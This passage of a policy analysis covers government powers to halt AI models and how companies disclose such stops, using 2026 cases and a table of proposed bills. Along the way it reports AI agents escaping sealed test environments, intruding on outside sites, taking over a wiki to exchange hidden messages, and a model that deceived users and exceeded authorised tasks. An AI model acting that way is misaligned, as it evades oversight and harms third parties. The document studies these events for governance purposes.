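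Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that result, but others agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had seen the Amazon report, called the government's response "way out of line" with the report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). If eight other models could do the same, switching off Fable 5 did little to protect anyone from this danger. It also took the model away from people who were using it to find and fix flaws.

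#### How the order ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

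Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026). He denied that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the order and said the government assesses frontier models itself, through CAISI. His account is puzzling because CAISI later praised the original safeguards. Either CAISI had not finished its assessment by 12 June, or the people who gave the order weighed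 the findings differently.

An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers share models with the government up to 30 days before release, and in it President Trump expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Kessler nevertheless told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. The scheme is not really voluntary for a developer that expects an overnight export order if it refuses. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and that OpenAI objected to this becoming the long-term practice.

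Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether the department had tested other models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when to restore access. A well-designed stop power would require officials to answer those questions in the order itself, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

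### The proposals compared

None of the proposals below had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

| Proposal and status | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Appeal | Does it cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced 23 July | A serious incident that has already happened | Secretary of homeland security | None stated | To the secretary within 48 hours; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Apparently not, if only the company uses the model |
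| Senate draft, debated in September and since stalled | A model deemed unsafe | US government | Not reported | Federal court | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, shown to lawmakers | Imminent risk of more than 50 people killed or injured, or over $1 billion in damage | US government | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic's letter to California, 15 October | A review that finds a "serious risk" | A court, at the government's request | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
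| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced | Not announced |

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the only one of these with a full published text. Ted Lieu, one of the four who wrote to Lutnick, introduced it. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down completely.

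The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". This includes unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. It also includes a model interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding an intention from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal nobody gave it, even if no damage results. The secretary's order would have to be proportionate, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and no reply within five days would count as a refusal.

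The bill would not let anyone block a release in advance, because it applies only after an incident has occurred. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not cover its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test. The government could have replied that the agents had left the test. A better bill would settle the point by covering any test that affects outsiders.

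Anthropic's proposals would let the government act earlier. Turan (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests, as aviation regulators do with aircraft. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes a draft in which the threat must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. The draft would also require developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access.

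In its letter to California, Anthropic leaves the decision to a court. CNA reports that the company also opposes a requirement to build switches that shut down entire models, and would rather disable a single agent or cut off a single customer. That is sensible when the company knows which agent is at fault. It would have helped less at OpenAI in 2026, where agents in separate tests were in contact with each other. A company can handle most incidents with targeted shutdowns, but it also needs to be able to shut down an entire model in cases like that.

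The same report describes the Senate draft, which a bipartisan group of senators was debating in September. Congress then left for its pre-election break, and the proposal had not moved forward by 28 October.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans for the Manchester Compact on 30 November. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that such principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. The compact itself would not give anyone the authority to halt a model, so governments would have to create that power separately.

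### How sure must a court be?

In most civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. If a judge applied that standard to the catastrophe itself, the government would have to show that a model would probably kill people, and a model with a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe would go on sale. But if a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless delay, any chance above 1% is enough to justify a stop.

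Legislators can avoid this by changing what the government has to prove. If a law banned the release of any model with more than a 1% chance of killing 50 people, the government would only have to show that the chance was probably above 1%. Experts would still disagree about the figure, but the judge would be deciding the right question. The phrase "serious risk" in Anthropic's letter leaves the judge to choose the figure. The word "imminently", which appears in reports of its draft bill, could exclude a model that helps someone make a biological weapon if the work takes a year.

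Courts can also act quickly. A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and, in urgent cases, without first hearing the other side. An order issued without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. To get a longer order, the government has to show, among other things, that it is likely to win the case and that irreparable harm is likely without the order. If Lutnick had needed a judge's approval, the two models could still have gone offline on 12 June, but by about 26 June he would have had to produce his evidence or ask for more time. Anthropic could then have shown the judge the results from the other eight models.

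### Should governments have this power?

The most basic argument for government stop powers is democratic legitimacy. A dangerous model puts people at risk who have no vote in the company that built it, while voters can at least remove a government whose decisions they dislike. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, cites Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview as an example. The decision may have been responsible, but the public had to rely on the discretion of a few executives, and a different chief executive might have released the model.

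A law can also bind every competitor at once. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because it did not want to stop while others carried on, and a stop rule that applied to every developer would remove that objection within the country that passed it. The rule would not bind developers abroad, though a country can bar their models from its market, as the EU can. The June order did not stop Anthropic's competitors, which went on selling models that could reproduce the result in question.

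A regulator doesn't have to be able to build a model to judge the evidence for its safety. It can make the developer supply that evidence and pay outside experts to challenge it. The usual objection is that governments lack the expertise, and Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. However, CAISI's part in the June episode suggests that the American government already had capable testers. It lacked a rule requiring officials to hear from them before acting.

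Political misuse is a more serious danger, because a government that can stop a model for safety reasons can also threaten to stop one whose maker has criticised it. When the June export order was issued, Anthropic was still fighting in court the Pentagon's February decision to label it a supply chain risk. After the order, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. This doesn't prove that the order was political, but it gave Anthropic's customers and competitors good reason to wonder whether it was.

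In an essay published days before the order and quoted by Rozenshtein, Amodei asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Published reasons, one standard for all developers and an early hearing before a judge would make misuse of the power harder. An official could still apply a neutral standard to one company and overlook another. A company that suspects this should be able to make the official disclose how competing models scored on the same test.

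Large companies might also capture the regulator and make it serve their interests. Hatheway notes that CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as the industry's main contact in government. Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. Heavy testing duties are also easier for a rich company to meet than for a new one. Lieu's bill addresses this by exempting companies that earn less than $500 million from the technology, but a start-up with wealthy investors and no customers could then train a very dangerous model and remain exempt. A threshold based on the model's abilities would leave fewer gaps than one based on revenue.

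The remaining objection is delay. A month's wait before each release adds up when a company releases several models a year, and the people who defend computer systems have to wait along with everyone else. Legislators could limit the delay by setting a deadline for the government, after which ordinary releases would proceed and only irreversible ones would stay on hold.

Governments can also be too slow to stop a training run or release. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) recalls that the Commission opened cases against several large online platforms soon after it gained similar powers over them, but imposed no fines in the first year. An AI company may release several new models in that time. A regulator that needs months to reach a final decision therefore needs the power to order a short halt while it investigates.

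### Promises to act on a warning, and copies nobody can recall

Britain has no AI law with a stop power, so for now it relies on AI companies' cooperation. In October 2026 a parliamentary committee asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they would do if MI5, MI6, GCHQ or the AI Security Institute warned them that a model was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish news report, summarises their answers. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said that the company would check such a warning immediately and give it the highest priority. He said that if OpenAI controlled the model, it could halt training or deployment, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth Smith, for Anthropic, said that the company would take a model off the market if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence of danger.

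These assurances are useful, but the company would still decide whether the evidence was convincing. In June, Anthropic examined the evidence that had alarmed the US government and found it unconvincing. Anthropic may well have been right, but a company could also reject a correct warning from a British agency, and the agency would have no power to order it to stop.

Both men added that their companies do not always control a model when another firm hosts it. Anthropic's models, for example, are also available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An order to the developer alone might not remove every hosted copy, so a government that wants to be sure of stopping a model would also need the power to order hosts to act and an up-to-date list of them. Lieu's bill might cover a large cloud provider if it earns enough from the model.

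Published weights are even harder to control. American export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so they may stop applying as soon as the weights are published. The European Commission could order a company to withdraw a published model and fine it for refusing. Large websites would probably delete their copies, but copies on private computers would remain.

An official therefore has to act before publication. EU law partly allows for this, because companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office could then start its talks with the company early and ask whether it plans to publish the weights. But Article 93 refers to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, so the Commission probably could not use it to forbid a release in advance.

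## Disclosing a stop decision

A company that has just stopped its own model may be the only one that knows the model is dangerous, and officials can act before it spreads only if someone tells them. Other developers, customers and investors may also need to know. New laws require AI companies to report certain incidents but seldom require them to report a stop, so most of what outsiders know about the stops of 2026 comes from notices the companies chose to publish.

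### Who needs to know, and how soon

The people told about a stop need the information for different reasons, and few need all of it. The times below are suggestions, because no AI law sets deadlines for disclosing a stop.

| Recipient | What they need | How soon | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Which jobs have stopped, what they may still run and whom to ask | At once | Details of an attack, except from those who are fixing the fault |
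| Board | The evidence, who ordered the stop and any dissent | The same day | Nothing |
| Regulators | The danger, where copies of the model are and whether outsiders are at risk | 24 hours if outsiders are at risk, otherwise 72 | Commercial details with no bearing on the risk |
| Other developers | The kind of fault and how to check for it | As soon as it might affect them | Model design, training methods and working attack instructions |
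| Customers | Which services stop or change, and for how long | Before the change, or with it in an emergency | The internal evidence |
| Investors | Whatever would change a reasonable investor's view of the company | At the same moment as the public | The same as from the public |
| Public | What stopped, why, and what would restart it | Within a week | Anything that would help an attacker |

Organisations that a model has already harmed should hear sooner than most of these. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government site for health statistics. OpenAI found the intrusion on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's Romanian article *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The site's operators could have spent those 30 days looking for the weakness.

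A company disclosing a stop decision can easily forget to tell other developers, who often share its suppliers. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* links to a report naming one testing firm, Irregular, as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that halts its tests over such a fault can help the others avoid it by telling them. Competition law limits what rivals can discuss, because agreeing on when to resume may amount to agreeing to hold back products. A shared body could pass on the warning without that risk. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could fill this role.

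### Reporting an incident and reporting a stop

A stop is a decision that may follow an incident, such as a death or a theft of model weights, or prevent one. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classed OpenAI's August pause of work on Astra as a "hazard" because no harm had occurred (OECD, *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks*, 2026). A law that requires developers to report only incidents will therefore miss the most effective stops, those that prevent harm.

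| Rules | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and so shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
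| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours after the company concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents in which the company's model played a part | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |

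The European periods run from the day the company learns of its model's involvement. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Companies can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, which itself requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay.

Even when a company has to report an incident, its report may not reveal a decision to stop. California asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A company could supply all four without mentioning that it had halted training. The European form is better because it has a question about what the company has done in response.

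Two invented cases at Tarn Labs show what falls outside these rules.

Halfway through a training run, testers find that a snapshot of a new model can help a skilled team design a biological weapon. Tarn's safety board ends the run and locks the weights away. Nobody has suffered harm, stolen anything or used the model outside the test team, so Tarn has no incident to report under any of the three sets of rules. It doesn't have to file a release report either, because it has released nothing. The European Commission may know that the model exists, since developers must notify it of their largest models, but Tarn does not have to explain why it never released the model. A competitor may be a few months from building a model with the same ability.

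In the other case, an agent in a sealed test finds a way to reach a public chatbot and asks it a few harmless questions. Tarn halts all training for 11 days. The agent injured nobody, damaged nothing and did not try to hide what it was doing, so California's and New York's definitions do not cover this. Tarn's lawyers could also argue that a few questions to a public website are not a serious breach under the Code. If the agent had disguised its requests to get past a monitor, SB 53 might apply, but the report would be about the deception and could still omit the 11-day halt.

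OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has no separate procedure for reporting a stop, though it describes how staff investigate incidents and report them within the legal deadlines. Its model reports cover models within the framework's scope, mainly those the company has released. A model that OpenAI shelves before launch could therefore leave no public record.

OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a German wiki to exchange messages, and is now drafting a framework for disclosing misalignment, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*. The framework may offer a chance to get stop decisions disclosed as well. But if it covers only misbehaviour, a company that stops a model before it misbehaves will still have nothing to disclose.

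### What a stock-market listing adds

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it became subject to disclosure rules that cover any stop decision investors would care about, even if nobody was in danger.

American securities law does not require a company to announce all important news immediately. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main anti-fraud rule, lets investors sue over a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, but not over silence alone. If Tarn were listed and told analysts that its next model was on schedule while a stop was in force, it would risk such a suit.

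Courts weigh an uncertain event's probability against its size, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Suppose Tarn expects a new model to bring in $8 billion next year, and a stop has a 25% chance of costing it half of that. The expected loss is $1 billion, which would probably matter to investors in a company with total revenue of $20 billion, even though the most likely outcome is a short delay that costs little.

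A general warning about a risk is not enough once the event has happened. In its 2018 guidance on cybersecurity disclosure, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave the example of a company that has suffered a serious attack, and said that warning investors only that attacks may occur would probably not be enough. By the same reasoning, if Anthropic were already delaying a model, the warning in its prospectus to expect decisions that might hurt the share price would not be enough by itself.

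Anthropic's chief executive disclosed the training delay on 30 November, the same month as the listing, so the date of the decision matters. If Anthropic decided on the delay before it sold the shares, buyers could ask whether the prospectus should have mentioned it. If it decided afterwards, the only question is how quickly it had to tell the market.

The SEC gives companies four business days to file a notice, called a Form 8-K, about certain events. These don't include a training halt, but they do include a material cybersecurity incident, which can be unauthorised activity on the company's own systems that puts them or their data at risk. An escaped AI agent could well meet that definition. The company may delay the filing if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also expect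 companies to promptly disclose news likely to affect their share price, with some exceptions.

A listed company must also be careful about who hears of a stop first. Axios reported that OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House of its plans to delay Astra, and that a few days before the public notice, OpenAI staff had described a deliberate research slowdown at a security conference. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a listed company may not give important unpublished news to analysts, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, before everyone else. It can still warn a regulator or a rival's security team in confidence. Employees who know of an important unpublished stop may not trade the company's shares. At Anthropic, those employees could include many of the 200 or more people who read an unredacted Risk Report.

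### What the companies disclosed in 2026

OpenAI disclosed the pause of Astra work within a day of the conclusion that led to it. Its other notices took longer.

| Event | Decision or start | Public notice | Delay | What the notice left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts research runs with internet tools | About 20 July | 18 August | About 29 days | Who ordered it |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | Late July | 18 August | About 18 to 28 days | Exact dates; who ordered it |
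| OpenAI pauses some Astra work | Night of 6–7 August | 7 August | Less than a day | Which activities; who ordered it; next update |
| OpenAI halts its most capable models | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days | Who ordered it; next update |
| OpenAI restarts training | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days | Who approved the restart |

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) gives the date of the two-week pause. If the pause began between 21 and 31 July, it ended at least four days before the public heard of it. The notice of 18 August disclosed that the largest planned training run was still on hold. Outsiders could use that information, but they had only the company's word for the completed pause.

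In September OpenAI disclosed the halt while it was still in force, but left its scope unclear. The notice quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* covered training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparedness work on self-improving AI, wrote on X that "all inference" remained stopped, which would cover every use of those models. Outsiders could not tell whether staff could still ask one of them a question. Kahn adds that the research firm Transluce had found signs of another agent attacking a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and that OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

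OpenAI took more than four times as long to announce the restart as to announce the halt. For 22 days, anyone relying on the September notice would have thought the most capable models were idle. Developers should announce a restart at least as promptly as a stop, because the risk returns with the restart.

OpenAI was more candid about the repairs in its October statement. In the passage quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it conceded that its test agents had escaped from sealed environments and reached the live internet before it fixed the faults. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses from a separate review, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the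 two groups had not verified OpenAI's fixes for these weaknesses. OpenAI described the halt again on 18 November, 59 days after the incident, in a general post about its safeguards.

Companies also disclosed models they were holding back from general release. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company did so because, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went beyond the tasks users had authorised.

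The decision to shelve the model covered only its release. ITPro reports that OpenAI did not disclose whether it would keep testing the model internally, and according to the Wall Street Journal article quoted by thezvi, the company hoped to train future models from the same base. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether people inside OpenAI were still exposed to the behaviour that had ruled out a release.

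Anthropic announced the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April, at least 36 days after it began using the model internally. It released a safer version to the public in June. Readers could see from the system card why most customers could not get access to the original.

Google's case is harder to interpret. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), and Kavukcuoglu announced general access on 13 October. Between those dates, selected cybersecurity partners had the model and Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release scheme, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). Google gave no release date at first. It also dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June. Either the delayed release or the cancellation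 may have been purely commercial. A company that holds a model back for safety should name the rule or the risk, or outsiders will mistake ordinary delays for safety stops and overlook real safety stops.

### What disclosure can cost

A notice can reveal that a dangerous ability exists. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be able to break into well-defended systems without human help, spies could infer that the weights were worth stealing, and rivals that the ability was within reach. But OpenAI disclosed only the level of ability without naming a technique, and it announced stronger protection for the weights in the same notice. Defenders had almost four weeks' warning before the model's release on 3 September. A notice about a biological weapon would need more care, because just naming a promising approach could help someone who had not thought of it.

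Details of an escape are more useful to attackers than the news that one happened. Sam Altman promised to be as transparent as possible about the September incident, but left it to other companies to disclose the flaws that OpenAI's agents had found in their systems. While testing its repairs, OpenAI also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and Brotli's maintainers have since published corrected versions. If OpenAI had described the flaw before then, it would have protected its reputation for openness but put everyone who used the tool at risk.

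A possible fall in the share price is a poor reason to keep a stop decision secret. If the stop has reduced the company's value, secrecy only shifts the loss to people who buy shares before the news comes out.

The most serious cost is that embarrassment may discourage stops. Let *p* again be the probability of danger, *L* the loss from wrongly allowing a dangerous step and *C* the cost of a needless delay. Suppose that announcing any stop, needed or not, also costs the company *D* in embarrassment. It will then compare *pL* with (1 − *p*)*C* + *D*, and stop only when

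*p* > (*C* + *D*)/(*C* + *L*).

If *L* is again 99 times *C* and the embarrassment is as bad for the company as four needless delays, the threshold rises from 1% to 5%, and it lets through a model with a 3% chance of disaster.

Keeping a stop secret would remove *D* only until the news leaked, and the company would then have to explain the silence as well as the stop. It is better to reduce *D*. A company could publish the number of stops every quarter, including quarters with none, so that a single stop looked routine. Critics can also help by giving credit, as the blogger thezvi does in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, which credits OpenAI both for pausing an internal deployment to build safeguards and for describing the pause in detail.

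Disclosure also has a benefit: competitors can respond to a stop decision by holding back their own models only if they know about it. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI or another rival caught up.

### Staged notices, sealed reports and redactions

In a staged disclosure, a company announces a stop within days and publishes the details once it is safe to do so. Security researchers already work this way. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The company may never publish the rest, so its first notice should give a date for doing so. On 18 August OpenAI promised a technical report on the Hugging Face incident "in the coming weeks", without giving a date, and published it later that month.

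When details may stay dangerous for years, the company can give a full sealed report to a regulator or another trusted outsider and tell the public that the report exists. California already exempts companies' incident reports from public records requests, and its emergency office must publish anonymised yearly summaries starting in 2027. The recipient of a sealed report needs the staff to read it and the power to object, or the company could use sealing to hide bad news while appearing responsible.

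The company could publish a sealed report's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Almost any change to the file produces a different code, so an outsider who later obtained the report could compute its hash and compare it with the published one to check that nobody had altered the report.

Redaction suits documents that are mostly safe to publish. Anthropic's main reasons for redacting a Risk Report are legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, though it allows for others. It promises to mark every redaction in the public version and to try to give a brief reason, but warns that the reasons will often be very general. Outside reviewers, when there are any, assess whether the redactions fairly balance the company's interests and the public's. They also report whether any redacted passage is relevant to a disagreement they have with Anthropic.

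Marking every cut is a protection because it lets readers see where the gaps are. But Anthropic's list of reasons for redaction includes trade secrets as well as public safety, and a reason like "intellectual property" is too general to be of much use to readers. A more specific reason, such as "We have removed the method of escape until the supplier fixes the flaw", would show when the passage could safely appear. However, a specific reason can also give away sensitive information, as when a redaction explained as "details of a new toxin" reveals that the model can design one.

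These redaction rules also apply only to documents that Anthropic has to publish. If it stopped a model during training and never used it, the policy would not require any report.

For most stops, a short public notice within a week and a full sealed report would protect the dangerous details without hiding the decision. The notice should be delayed only for the very few abilities whose existence is itself too sensitive to reveal. Someone outside the company should have to approve the delay and renew it every month, much as the US attorney general can postpone a cybersecurity filing.

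### The minimum notice

A useful notice needs to state what the company stopped and when, who ordered the stop and under which rule, what remains in use, the conditions for restarting, and the date of the next update. In its September notice, OpenAI clearly described the training it had stopped and gave two conditions for restarting, but it did not name a decision-maker or set a date for an update. If OpenAI had promised weekly updates, the public would have learned of the restart by 9 October, two weeks earlier than it did.

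For the 11-day halt in the invented case above, Tarn Labs could publish all seven in one paragraph:

> At 02:10 on 4 May, Tarn Labs halted all training of its Kestrel model. Ana Ruiz, our head of safety, gave the order under rule 7 of our safety policy, which requires a halt when a model leaves its test environment. No one may run Kestrel for any purpose. Customers can still use Heron, which was not part of the test. We will restart training only after an outside team has tried and failed to repeat the escape, and the safety board has voted to proceed. We are withholding the method of escape because a supplier has not yet fixed the flaw, but we will publish the method by 2 August. We will publish our next update on 11 May, or on the day we restart if that is sooner.
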